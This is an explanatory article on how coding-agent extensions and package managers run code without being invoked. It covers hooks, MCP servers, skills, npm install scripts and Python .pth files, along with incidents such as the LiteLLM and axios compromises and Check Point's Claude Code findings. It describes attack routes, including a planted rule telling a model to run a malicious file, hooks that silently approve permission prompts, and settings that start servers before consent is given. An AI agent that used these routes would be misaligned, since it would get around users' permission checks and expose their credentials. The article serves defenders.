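# Implicit code execution in AI agent tools, plugins and packages

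## What it means for an extension to run without being invoked

Implicit code execution happens when a program runs as a side effect of another act, such as installing a package, opening a folder or starting a session, without anyone asking for it to run. Programming tools have long worked this way, and the practice has spread to coding agents, in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine. Well-known coding agents include Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Gemini CLI (Google) and Cursor. Developers extend these agents with packages, plugins and configuration files, many of which can run code or gain permissions without a request from the user.

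Suppose a developer receives a repository (a folder of source code) as a take-home task for a job interview. The developer clones it (copies it to a laptop), opens the folder in a coding agent, and agrees when the agent asks whether to trust the contents. A program from the repository starts immediately, before the developer has typed a prompt. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) reports this result for both Codex and Claude Code. In the Codex test, a settings file in the repository named a local program that supplies tools to the agent. Codex launched that program before the model had produced any output and without the developer approving a shell command.

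### The parts of an extended agent

The settings file in that example is one of the project settings, which are configuration files that come with a repository's code and that the agent reads. Other extensions can be in the same folder or come from elsewhere. A package manager, such as npm for JavaScript, downloads and installs packages, which are libraries that other people have published. A package can include an install script, a command that the package manager runs during installation. A hook is a command that the agent program runs when a set event occurs. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation lists events that occur once per session, once per turn of the conversation, or on every use of a tool.

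An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as database queries, to an agent through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Some MCP servers are remote web services, while a local one is a process that the agent starts on the user's machine. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to need it. A plugin is an installable bundle that can contain skills, hooks and MCP servers. Plain instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, contain text that the agent includes in the model's context in every session.

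*Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 32,564 established GitHub projects and found configuration for a coding agent, mostly instruction files, in 2,853 of them, about 9%. For each of the four tools with enough data to judge, hooks, skills and MCP servers each appeared in at most a fifth of that tool's repositories. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 repositories that combined at least two types of component, and found MCP configuration in 1,063 and hooks or settings files in 533. Its search favoured repositories that advertise agent tooling and excluded those with instruction files alone, so its figures reflect people who share elaborate setups rather than developers in general.

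On an ordinary computer, a process has the rights of the user who started it, and most extensions inherit those rights. Anthropic warns that when a plugin runs something, "it runs as you". According to *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (Kapner, 2026), this means full access to the terminal, local files and environment variables, which are named values where developers often keep passwords and access keys. Hooks run in Claude Code's own environment. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that local MCP servers and the scripts inside skills can also act with the user's privileges. However, the same skill runs inside a sandbox (a confined environment) when a developer uses it through Anthropic's API.

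An agent's permission prompts do not cover everything an extension can run. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in manual mode prompts the user before the model edits a file or runs a command that can change something. But a hook is a command that the agent program runs without a request from the model, so it does not trigger this prompt. Project-defined MCP servers have their own approval prompt.

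### From a file on disk to a running program

CodeNote's *Opening a Folder Can Run Malware* explains that cloning a repository only writes files to disk. At that point an extension is only present. It is loaded once the agent program has read the files and registered what they define. It is activated when it becomes able to run code or influence the agent, and executed when its code runs. The extension also needs permissions, meaning that the operating system or the agent lets it access files, networks or credentials without asking again. Permissions need not come last. A local server has the user's rights from its first instruction, while a Claude Code skill can list tools that the model may then use for one turn without asking.

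Li and colleagues formally describe how a skill passes through these stages in small steps. At startup, the agent loads a pair *m* for each skill, its name and description. When a request *q* arrives, the model in effect computes a relevance function *r(q, m)*, which equals 1 if the skill seems to apply and 0 if not. The agent reads the full instructions only if the result is 1, and it opens further files or runs scripts only if those instructions call for it. Because the description is in the model's context from the start, even an unused skill has some influence on the agent. The skill's author writes *m*, and so also influences whether the agent loads the skill.

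Execution is implicit when an extension reaches a later stage without anyone having decided that it should. In Claude Code, for example, a plugin that a user installs is enabled by default, along with any other plugin it depends on, unless its author or the marketplace has set a different default. The plugin's MCP servers then start automatically, and its hooks run whenever their events occur, though the user decided only to install it. Anthropic notes that with a local or custom marketplace, the installation screen may state only that Claude Code will discover the components at installation, in which case the user cannot see them beforehand.

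Automatic execution is not always implicit. A developer who writes a hook in a personal settings file has decided that it should run every time. If the developer then commits the hook to a shared repository, it also runs for a colleague who has never looked at it. For the colleague the execution is implicit, though the mechanism and the command are identical. (The colleague may have accepted a trust prompt, and people disagree about how much that settles.)

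In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the mismatch between what users approve and what skills do the "consent gap". Li and colleagues define this gap more exactly as *A* \ *D*, where *A* is the set of all actions open to the agent and *D* is the set of actions the skill declares. The user considers *D*, but the approval in practice grants *A* for every later session. Isolation can shrink *A*, and an honest author can make *D* complete, but the skill standard requires neither.

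### What sets the code running

SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* names seven common tools whose configuration files can contain a shell command: the editors VS Code and Cursor, the agents Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and the package managers npm, Composer and Bundler. Some run the command when dependencies install or tests run, others when a folder opens or a session starts. Datadog Security Labs adds that code can also run when an interpreter starts, because Python, Node.js and Bash all check environment variables or startup files before they run the requested script. Claude Code can also update plugins at startup without a user request, and Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial* reports that it does so by default for official marketplaces but not for third-party ones.

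| Trigger | What runs | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Install | An install script in the package | The package's author chose the command. The developer, or the agent, chose to install. |
| Interpreter start | Startup code that the interpreter loads ahead of the requested program | Whoever controls the startup file or environment variable. The user asked for a different program. |
| Folder open | A task in the editor's project settings | Someone with write access to the repository, usually subject to a one-time trust prompt. |
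| Session start | Hooks and local MCP servers | The author of the project settings or plugin. The user wanted to start the agent. |
| Skill load | Commands embedded in the skill's text | The skill's author chose the commands. The user or the model chose the skill. |
| Tool listing | No new code, but the server's descriptions of its tools can reach the model | The server's author. Nobody has called a tool yet. |
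| Update | A newer version of something already approved | The publisher. The user approved an earlier version. |

The session-start row applies to more than one vendor's tools. The security company Adversa AI tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI, and all four could start a project's MCP servers as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt.

### Host-run code and model-steered action

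Tool listing differs from the other rows in the table because it delivers text, which can do harm only if the model acts on it. A malicious commit from June 2026 used both this route and the separate one that hooks take. The commit belonged to Miasma, a worm that spread through public repositories, and changed six files, five of which existed only to launch the sixth. According to Pillar Security, which analysed the commit, it registered session-start hooks for Claude Code and Gemini CLI and a task that VS Code runs when the folder opens. For Cursor, it added a rule that is always in the model's context and tells the model to run the sixth file.

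In this example, the host programs Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code start the file themselves, and the launch doesn't appear in the model's context. Training a model to refuse malicious instructions therefore doesn't protect against host-run code, and neither does a monitor that reads only the model's reasoning and tool calls. The control has to be in the host program or the operating system, for instance as a review step before the process starts or a sandbox around it.

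In Cursor the model had to read the rule and then issue the command, which gives a defender more chances to stop it. Daniel Vaughan (2026), writing about Codex, considers this a strong defence because an instruction file cannot execute anything, the model must choose to comply, and the command must then pass the user's approval policy. He is right about the file, but the approval policy may be weak. In interactive terminal sessions, Claude Code now defaults to a mode where a classifier model, not the user, reviews most risky actions. Repositories can also include their own approvals. Kapner and colleagues found settings that pre-approve unrestricted shell access or similarly broad commands in 67 of their 2,660 setups, and skills that pre-approve tools just as broadly in 101. They counted declarations and did not measure what happened when agents loaded them.

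Skills combine the two routes. When a model chooses to load a skill in Claude Code, the host program runs any commands embedded in the skill's text and passes the model only their output. Ordinary scripts in a skill pose a milder version of the same problem, since the model issues the command to run a script but can do so without having read its source code.

### Why tools activate extensions automatically

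Extensions run without being invoked mainly so that teams can share a setup. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) reported serious flaws, since fixed, in Claude Code's project settings, but they accept that such settings are useful because developers who clone a project get the same configuration as their teammates without assembling it by hand. Commands that run at the start of a session can also prepare an environment, load credentials and check tool versions, according to the security company Tenable. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* presents hooks as a way to automate small repeated tasks, such as running a code formatter after every edit or pasting the same background into each new session. Install scripts are useful because some packages contain components in languages such as C++, which the installer may have to compile for the user's particular machine.

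Automatic hooks can also improve security. A team can use one to block changes to production files, and the hook is useful because it runs whether or not the model calls it. A platform that abolished automatic execution would lose this safeguard. It is harder to decide whose hooks should run, and after what kind of approval.

### How agent extensions compare with older ones

Browser makers, editor makers and package registries have had to decide how much power to give third-party code. Liu and colleagues compare five of the resulting ecosystems.

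| Property | Browser extensions | Editor plugins | npm packages | MCP servers | Agent skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | Sandboxed | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Loads dynamically | Yes | At install | At install | Yes | Yes |
| Vetting | Moderate | Moderate | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Autonomy | None | Low | None | Varies | High |
| Attack surface | Web page, network | Files, network | Build process | Files, network, language model | Files, network, language model |

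Browser extensions differ from the rest because the browser confines their code. Skills resemble npm packages in their access to the machine and the lack of checks before publication, but a language model also interprets a skill's text and acts on it. The ratings are coarse. Skills have "full" execution in Claude Code on a laptop but not in the sandboxed API, which is why Li and colleagues separate what the skill standard fixes from what each product decides. A low rating in the autonomy row does not protect against implicit execution, since an npm package has no autonomy in this sense but its install script can still run without anyone invoking it.

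ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024, avoided most of the problem. They ran no code on the user's machine. According to Li and colleagues, each plugin declared a fixed set of operations, passed a mandatory review, and worked only in conversations where the user had enabled it. Few developers or users adopted plugins. Li and colleagues attribute this to the same restrictions: developers had to write a formal interface description, and a plugin could make typed requests to a remote server but could not encode a multi-step procedure, which is what people now write skills for.

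## Code that runs when a package is installed or an interpreter starts

Packages gave attackers a way to run code implicitly long before coding agents existed. For sixteen years, `npm install` ran commands written by the author of any package in a project's dependency tree (Robert, 2026). npm stopped doing this by default in July 2026. An installed Python package can add code that runs whenever any program starts in the same Python installation, though this route is less well known. Agents and the libraries they depend on use JavaScript and Python heavily.

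### What happens during `npm install`

A JavaScript project lists the packages it needs in a file called package.json, usually with a range of acceptable versions for each. A common kind of range accepts any later minor or bug-fix release. npm looks up each package in its registry, the public server where authors publish, and picks a version within the range. It then does the same for the packages that each of those needs, until it has a complete tree. Besides the direct dependencies, which the developer chose, the tree can contain hundreds of indirect ones that other package authors chose.

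npm records the chosen versions in a lockfile so that later installs can reuse them. However, Nesbitt, a critic of npm's defaults, points out that `npm install` rewrites the lockfile if it no longer matches package.json. A stricter command, `npm ci`, stops with an error instead, but most tutorials teach the first one.

After downloading and unpacking packages, npm used to run up to three scripts from each one, in the order preinstall, install and postinstall. If a package came from a Git repository or a local folder, npm could also run a prepare script, which normally builds the package from source. These scripts are ordinary shell commands, and they ran with the permissions of whoever ran npm. On a build server, they could often read the credentials a team uses to publish its own software.

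npm let indirect dependencies run install scripts, just like direct ones, because there was no way to identify in advance which packages would need them. A package with C or C++ code to compile may be several levels down the dependency tree. Nesbitt estimates that only a "vanishingly small number" of packages need install scripts, but npm let every package run them, so a developer who added one library also let many strangers run commands.

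### Builds that no script declares

An npm package could run commands during installation even if it declared no install script. Packages with C or C++ code usually include a binding.gyp file, which contains instructions for the build tool node-gyp. According to GitHub (2026), which owns npm, npm ran node-gyp automatically when it found this file and no install script. The instructions can include shell commands, which node-gyp runs to get output the build needs.

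Hive Security (2026) reports that attackers used this route in 57 packages and more than 286 versions on 3 June 2026. This was one wave of the Shai-Hulud family of worms. Earlier waves had relied mainly on preinstall scripts, and by then many security tools checked for those. A tool that inspected only the scripts in package.json could miss the new trigger. Worms in this family also added optional dependencies hosted in Git repositories, and npm ran those dependencies' prepare scripts while fetching them.

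### The warning of 2016

Researcher Sam Saccone told npm in January 2016 that install scripts made a self-spreading worm possible. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, made the problem public that March in *npm fails to restrict the actions of malicious npm packages* (2016). The notice describes three features of npm that are dangerous in combination: projects accepted new versions of their dependencies automatically, developers stayed logged in to the registry, and nearly everyone used the same registry. An install script on a logged-in developer's machine could therefore publish infected versions of that developer's own packages, and the people who installed those would spread the infection further.

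npm answered Saccone within days that the feature worked as intended. It told CERT/CC that any step short of disabling scripts would require predicting what a given script would do, which it compared to the halting problem (no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever finish). If a worm appeared, npm would halt all publishing and restore the last good versions. In npm's *Package install scripts vulnerability*, the company concluded that "the utility of having installation scripts is greater than the risk of worms". It added that a malicious package could still do harm later, when a program loaded it.

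npm was right about the later loading. It was too optimistic about worms, since a single Shai-Hulud wave on 19 May 2026 reached 323 npm packages. The halting-problem argument is also weaker than it looks. It counts against a filter that tries to tell good scripts from bad ones, but npm could have asked developers which packages should run scripts at all. It adopted that design ten years later.

### The axios compromise

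Axios is a library for making web requests, with 83 million downloads a week. At the end of March 2026 an attacker took over the account of one of its maintainers. According to Nesbitt, the attacker first published a harmless package called plain-crypto-js and, eighteen hours later, a version containing malware. The attacker then released two new versions of axios that listed plain-crypto-js as a dependency.

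Installing either version also installed plain-crypto-js, whose install script added a remote access trojan, which lets an outsider control the computer. npm removed the two axios versions after two to three hours. The attack depended on npm letting indirect dependencies run install scripts, because nobody who used axios had chosen plain-crypto-js. A project whose lockfile still matched its package.json would have kept an older, clean version of axios.

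Axios averages about half a million downloads an hour. Fewer people must have received the malicious versions than that rate implies, because of lockfiles and cached copies, but even a short exposure of such a popular package is serious.

### Python's source archives and startup files

The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry for Python, distributes packages in two forms. A source archive contains the author's code and build instructions, and the installer runs the build on the user's machine, so the author's code can run during installation. A wheel is a ready-built archive that the installer only has to unpack. Wheels are so common that Robert reasonably considers the risk at installation "neutralised in practice", but a wheel can also contain a file that Python runs later.

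When Python starts, it normally loads a module called site before running the user's program. According to the official documentation, Python's *site*, this module looks in up to four folders, including those that hold installed packages, and reads every file whose name ends in .pth. These files exist mainly to list more folders where Python should look for code, but Python executes any line in them that begins with the word "import". *PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026) calls this a side effect of the implementation. A package author can put any number of statements on such a line by separating them with semicolons.

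Some legitimate tools rely on this behaviour. Coverage.py, which measures how much of a program its tests exercise, uses a .pth file to start measuring inside each new Python process that the tests launch, according to a contributor to the discussion of *PEP 829*. Both the developers of such tools and attackers want their code to run in programs that never mention it.

### LiteLLM, 24 March 2026

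LiteLLM is a Python library and server that gives programs a single interface to more than 100 providers of language models. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) reports that version 1.82.7 was uploaded at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The attackers had probably stolen the publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner that they had already compromised and that LiteLLM ran in its build process.

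StepSecurity (2026), a company that protects build systems, decoded both versions and found the same credential stealer in each. In 1.82.7, the attackers had placed the code inside the module for LiteLLM's proxy server, so it ran only when a program imported that module or started the server. Version 1.82.8 added a .pth file, so the code ran the next time any Python program started in that installation, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM.

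Accounts of the second trigger differ. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the malware "ran on install", and the software developer Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, wrote that installing the package was enough to trigger it. According to StepSecurity's more exact timeline, installation only wrote the file to disk, and the next Python process executed it. The delay might be only seconds on a build server, but it matters for defence because neither banning install scripts nor sandboxing the installation step would have stopped the code. StepSecurity also says that many scanners do not flag .pth files, because these files are a feature of the interpreter and not an install hook.

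The stealer collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, environment variables and many configuration files, encrypted them and sent them to the attackers. It also installed a background service that could download further programs. If it found suitable credentials for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across groups of machines, it tried to install the service on every machine in the group. Uninstalling LiteLLM therefore did not end the infection. LiteLLM's maintainers told affected users to replace every credential on the machine and check it for further compromise, and they released a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March.

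A mistake by the attackers exposed the attack quickly. The stealer ran in a new Python process, which read the .pth file and launched the stealer again. According to Integrity360, researchers at FutureSearch discovered the compromise at 11:48 UTC, after the multiplying processes had crashed their system. The attackers then flooded the public report on GitHub with meaningless comments and used a maintainer's account to close it.

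Estimates of the exposure vary widely. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the versions were live for about 40 minutes. Daniel Hnyk, cited in Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026), counted 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes. PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and counted more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures deserve the most weight because it runs the registry and imposed the quarantine.

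PyPI also used its count to estimate how many users had not pinned LiteLLM to an exact version. The package normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,700 a minute. Over 152 minutes, that comes to

1,700 × 152 ≈ 258,000 installs,

and 119,000 is about 46% of this total. PyPI concludes that between 40% and 50% of installs simply took the latest version. The calculation is rough, and it counts installs rather than machines, since one build server may install the same package many times a day.

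### Why AI infrastructure and agents are exposed

A LiteLLM server often holds a team's keys for several model providers, which makes it a good target. Many agent tools also include the library, and their users may never have heard of it. The projects that StepSecurity lists as reporting exposure or broken builds include Microsoft's GraphRAG, the coding agent OpenHands, and browser-use, a tool that lets agents operate a web browser. The command-line version of browser-use accepted any LiteLLM release from 1.82.2 onwards, so it fetched the malicious 1.82.8. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious releases to be installed. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made bundle of the server and everything it needs) were safe that day because the image pinned its dependencies to fixed versions.

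Agents also install packages themselves. Nesbitt singles out npx, a command that downloads an npm package and runs it immediately, because coding agents increasingly generate and execute npx commands. Without a lockfile or a waiting period, npx can pick up a malicious release as soon as it appears. An agent's permission prompt can show the user the command that the model proposes, but not the scripts in the packages that the command will download, so a user who approves "install the dependencies" also approves scripts that the prompt didn't show. The model doesn't see those scripts either unless it opens them.

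LiteLLM suffered a second attack on 21 October 2026. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes a credential stealer in a .pth file and a backdoor in sitecustomize.py, another file that Python loads at every start. The release was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, based on the German times in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026). The security company Wiz put the downloads at about 49,000, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials could access.

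After the March attack, LiteLLM built a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stronger checks, but in October an attacker took control of the release process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May, when LiteLLM committed the master key for an internal tool for running AI agents to a public repository. LiteLLM removed the file but never revoked the key, and the attacker used it to obtain tokens for the company's GitHub repositories. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A signature shows only which pipeline produced a package, so a valid signature did not reveal the attack. Unlike in March, the official Docker images were also affected, as several of their labels, including the one for the latest version, pointed to infected copies.

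### How package managers turned install scripts off

According to Robert, pnpm, an alternative to npm, was the first major JavaScript package manager to stop running dependencies' install scripts by default. Its version 10, released on 7 January 2025, runs them only for packages the developer has approved. Bun, a JavaScript runtime and package manager, runs them only for packages on a list of trusted dependencies. npm stopped running them by default in version 12, released on 8 July 2026.

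Several other languages never had the problem or removed it long ago. Robert's comparison also shows where it remains.

| Package manager or registry | Can a dependency's code run during installation? |
|---|---|
| npm | Only with approval, since July 2026 |
| pnpm | Only with approval, since January 2025 |
| Bun | Only for packages on the trusted list |
| Composer (PHP) | No install scripts from dependencies, though approved plugins can run |
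| Go | No, by design |
| Maven Central (Java) | No, by design |
| NuGet (.NET) | No, since a change of package format in 2017 |
| PyPI (Python) | Yes, if the installer builds from a source archive |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | Yes, for packages with native extensions |

npm 12 changes three defaults. It blocks preinstall, install and postinstall scripts from dependencies, together with the automatic node-gyp builds and the prepare scripts of packages from Git or local sources. It also refuses to fetch dependencies from Git repositories, and from other web addresses outside the registry, unless the user allows this. GitHub explains that a Git dependency could include a settings file that replaced the Git program npm was about to call. That gave its author a way to run code even when the user had disabled scripts.

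A developer who needs a blocked script approves the package with an npm command, which writes an entry in package.json. The team commits the file, so everyone on the project shares the same allowlist and the history shows when each entry appeared. According to npm's documentation, an approval covers one exact version by default, and a later release needs a new one. A developer can also record a refusal, which blanket approvals do not override. When npm skips a script, it lists the package at the end of the installation. Robert expects the change to break automated builds of projects with native code until someone approves the relevant packages.

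These defaults would have blocked the install script in the axios attack and the node-gyp builds of June 2026. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) confirms that both protections are on in the general release. Defaults matter because few people seek out such settings. The option to ignore all install scripts existed in 2016, but Robert has "almost never" seen anyone enable it in production. That is one practitioner's impression, but it is consistent with PyPI's estimate that nearly half of LiteLLM installs took whatever version was newest.

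### What the new defaults leave open

Blocking install scripts does not stop a dependency's code from running when a program imports it. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, the Python library of the model developer Mistral AI, whose code ran on import. LiteLLM users were unaffected because LiteLLM never imported that library. An attacker who controls a popular JavaScript package can likewise put malicious code in the package's main module and wait for a program to load it. Blocking install scripts does protect machines that download a package without using it, such as a server that only builds the software, but developers generally install packages to use them.

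Developers can also approve a script without reviewing it. npm provides one command that approves every package with a pending script. A developer whose build has failed has a strong reason to use it, and the resulting allowlist entries don't show whether anyone read the code. A coding agent with shell access could run the same command to fix a broken build, which would add approvals to the allowlist that no person had made.

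npm 12 protects a project from its dependencies, but it still runs the project's own scripts without approval. This is reasonable for the developer who wrote them. When a job applicant clones a take-home task, however, a stranger wrote the scripts and may have filled in the allowlist too.

Global installs and npx have no project file for storing an allowlist, so npm handles them through command-line options or the user's personal settings. With npx, the install script is less of a danger than the downloaded program itself, which npx is designed to run.

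A waiting period, or cooldown, covers some of these gaps. The package manager ignores any version younger than a set age, which gives researchers time to find malware anywhere in the package. pnpm 11 has enforced a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026. npm has offered a similar setting since February 2026 but leaves it off by default. PyPI recommends cooldowns to Python developers and gives three days as an example. The malicious versions of axios and LiteLLM were all gone within about three hours, so a one-day wait would have kept them out.

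PyPI accepts the usual objection that a cooldown also delays security fixes, but notes that the update services Dependabot and Renovate exempt security updates by default. Malware can still be found if everyone else waits to install new releases, because PyPI also relies on researchers who deliberately scan new uploads. Early installs can expose malware too, and the March attack was discovered because it crashed the computer of someone who had installed it early.

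PyPI also recommends lockfiles that contain a cryptographic hash of each package, so that the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. A lockfile without hashes records only names and version numbers. Even hashes protect a project only until someone updates the lockfile, and an update made during one of these attacks would have recorded the malicious version.

### Python's `.start` files

Barry Warsaw, a long-standing Python developer, proposed a change to .pth files on 31 March 2026, a week after the first LiteLLM attack. Python's Steering Council, which decides on changes to the language, accepted it on 24 April, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What is PEP 829?* (2026). The change arrived in Python 3.15, released on 9 October (Python, 2026).

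The proposal splits the two jobs of a .pth file between two files. The .pth file keeps the list of folders, and a package that needs to run code at startup adds a .start file. Each entry in the .start file names a module and a function inside it. When Python starts, it first reads all of these files and extends its search path, then imports each named module and calls the function. Anyone who lists the files in an installation can therefore see which ones start code, without parsing their contents.

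Python is phasing out the old import lines slowly so that existing packages keep working:

- In versions 3.15 to 3.17, Python still executes an import line unless the package also has a .start file of the same name. It mentions the deprecation only if the user asks for verbose output.
- Versions 3.18 and 3.19 will ignore import lines silently.
- Version 3.20 will warn about any that remain.

In Warsaw's draft, the warnings began as soon as Python stopped executing the lines. Participants in the discussion objected that packages that still supported older versions of Python would then produce warnings their users could do nothing about, so Warsaw delayed the warnings by two years.

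In the discussion of *PEP 829*, the main dispute was whether the change would improve security. One participant who reviews suspicious packages argued that moving the code elsewhere has "zero impact on safety". The participant said that scanners can already flag for human review any .pth file that does more than list folders, and that Python could restrict the existing files without a new format. Supporters replied that a scanner that only has to look for a type of file is simpler and harder to fool, and that companies that scan packages already examine functions inside modules, so their existing checks would cover startup code.

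The Steering Council largely agreed with the critics about the threat. When it accepted *PEP 829*, it asked Warsaw to state that the danger of a malicious package running code at startup was unchanged. In its view, the gain is that people can inspect a declared function more easily than a string of code. The LiteLLM attacks support the Council's view that the danger remains. Python 3.15, which was already out when the October attack took place, still executes import lines, and the attackers could have named a function in a .start file to the same effect. *PEP 829* does not cover the sitecustomize.py file that held the October backdoor.

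Python runs the entries in a .start file without confirmation every time it starts, whether or not the program uses the package. Because Python now reads all the files before it runs anything, a later version could apply a policy at that point to let administrators choose which packages may run startup code. Warsaw left the design of such a policy to a future proposal. For now, users can turn off startup code with an option that disables the site module, but this also stops Python from finding installed packages in the usual way.

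## Commands that run when a project is opened

A repository's configuration can contain commands that a coding agent or editor runs when a developer opens the folder or starts a session. Unlike install scripts, these commands run without anyone installing a package. In agents, they are hooks. Editors have an older equivalent, tasks that run when a folder opens.

### How a hook works

A hook combines an event, an optional filter and an action. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists 33 events for Claude Code as of November 2026, including the start and end of a session, the submission of a prompt, the moments before and after a tool call, and a change to a watched file. OpenAI's *Hooks* lists ten for Codex. When an event occurs, the agent program compares each hook's filter with the event's details, such as the tool's name, and runs every hook that matches. The action is usually a shell command.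 In Claude Code it can also be a request to a web address, a call to a tool on an MCP server, or a question to a second model.

Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* describes hooks as giving "deterministic control" because the model doesn't decide whether they run. If the same task were given as a written instruction, the model might not always follow it. OpenAI suggests using a hook to scan prompts for accidentally pasted API keys, a check that would be of little use if the model could skip it.

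Users may see little of what hooks do. When a formatting hook succeeds, Claude Code shows nothing in the conversation and writes the details to a debug log. A read-only menu lists each configured hook with its source and full command. According to Anthropic, users cannot disable a single hook without removing it from the configuration.

### Who can add a hook

Claude Code reads hooks from seven places, and different people control them. (A subagent is a helper agent that the main agent starts for part of a task.)

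| Location of the hook | Who controls it | When it is active |
|---|---|---|
| User settings | The developer | In all of the developer's projects |
| Project settings | Anyone who can commit to the repository | In that project, for everyone who clones it |
| Local project settings | The developer | In that project, on one machine |
| Managed settings | The organization's administrators | Across the organization |
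| Plugin | The plugin's author | While the plugin is enabled |
| Skill | The skill's author | From the skill's first use until the session ends |
| Subagent | The author of the subagent's file | While that subagent is running |

When an event occurs, Claude Code and Codex both run all matching hooks in parallel, wherever the hooks were defined. OpenAI points out that one hook therefore cannot prevent another from starting, so an organization's protective hook can't block a malicious one that arrived with a repository. Administrators can instead set a policy that makes either product ignore hooks from users, projects and most plugins.

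Individual users have less control. Claude Code has a setting that disables all hooks, but project settings take precedence over user settings, so a repository can turn hooks back on for someone who had disabled them. A command-line option overrides the project settings for a single session. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also reloads hooks when a settings file changes, so a new hook can become active during a session. Users can add a hook that logs or blocks such changes.

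### Session-start hooks and tool-call hooks

Some hooks check a tool call before it runs. In an example from Anthropic, the model proposes a shell command that deletes a build folder. The hook's filter matches deletion commands, so Claude Code passes the full command to the hook's script. The script finds that the command would delete a whole folder without confirmation and returns a refusal with a reason. Claude Code then blocks the command and shows the model the reason. If the script had returned nothing, the normal permission check would have followed.

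A session-start hook runs when a session begins or resumes, and again after the user clears the conversation or Claude Code summarizes it to save space. It has no proposed action to check, and it can't stop the session. If it returns a blocking error, Claude Code displays a notice and continues. Any plain text it prints goes into the model's context, so it can influence the model as well as run code.

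Attackers have a reason to prefer session-start hooks, which run without a prompt or any output from the model. A malicious tool-call hook has the same access to the machine but runs only when the model uses a tool. Datadog Security Labs reports that three malicious npm packages have planted session-start hooks in Claude Code projects.

Tool-call hooks are also weaker safeguards than they seem. By default, if a hook's script crashes, times out or has a mistyped path, Claude Code usually lets the action go ahead. Since version 2.1.295, a hook's author can choose to have such failures block the action instead. OpenAI describes its tool-call hooks as "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do the same work through another tool. Anthropic recommends its permission system over hooks for firm limits.

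Hooks can also remove safeguards. In both agents, a hook can run when the program is about to ask the user for permission and answer on the user's behalf. Anthropic warns that such a hook with an empty filter would approve every tool permission prompt, including those for file writes and shell commands.

### Tasks that run when a folder opens

Code editors had a similar feature before coding agents existed. In VS Code, a task is a saved command, such as one that builds the project or runs its tests. Teams keep tasks in a file in the repository and can mark one to run whenever someone opens the folder. This can save time if, for example, a project needs a development server running in the background.

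The same feature lets a repository's author run a command on the machine of anyone who opens it, even someone who only wants to read the code. VS Code therefore asks whether the user trusts the folder. According to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*, the answer determines whether VS Code and its extensions can execute the project's code without explicit approval. Microsoft advises unsure users to leave the folder in Restricted Mode, where they can still browse and edit files.

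This protection depends on how people answer the question. In the Contagious Interview campaign, described by Microsoft and summarized by Datadog Security Labs, fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust a malicious project that they believed was part of a job application, and VS Code then ran a task from the project. SafeDep believes that most developers click through such prompts without reading them, and that almost nobody reviews the configuration files behind them.

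A coding agent can also write a task file itself. According to Docker's *Workspace trust*, agents in Docker's sandboxes can change any file in the project folder without asking, including editor tasks and Git hooks, which are commands that Git runs at events such as a commit. By default, the changes appear immediately on the user's machine, so a command that an agent wrote inside the sandbox could run outside it the next time the user opens the folder in an editor. Docker tells users to review these changes as they would a contribution from a stranger.

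### Check Point's study of Claude Code

Donenfeld and Vanunu, of the security company Check Point, investigated what a repository's settings could make Claude Code do. They reported three flaws to Anthropic between July and October 2025, and Anthropic fixed all of them before they published the study on 25 February 2026.

The first flaw concerned hooks. The researchers added a session-start hook to a project's settings that opened the Calculator, a harmless stand-in for malware. When they started Claude Code in the folder, they saw a trust prompt warning that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". Claude Code asked for permission before running shell commands proposed by the model, so they expected it to do the same for the hook. When they accepted the trust prompt, the Calculator opened immediately. An attacker could have used the hook to run any other command.

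Anthropic fixed this by rewriting the prompt. According to GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), an entry in a public database of security advisories, the old text did not make clear that accepting would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without further confirmation. The new text makes this clear, but a project's hooks still run once the user accepts. Anthropic also told the researchers that it planned more detailed controls.

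The new prompt included a notice that Claude Code might run the commands that start a project's MCP servers. Donenfeld and Vanunu thought this would make users harder to fool, so they looked for a way to run a command without any consent. They found two settings that approve MCP servers in advance, either all of a project's servers or only those named in a list. A repository could include these in its own project settings, so the author of a server could also approve it. In the researchers' test, the server's start command ran before they could read the trust prompt and opened the Calculator on top of it. Refusing to trust the folder at that point would not have stopped the command.

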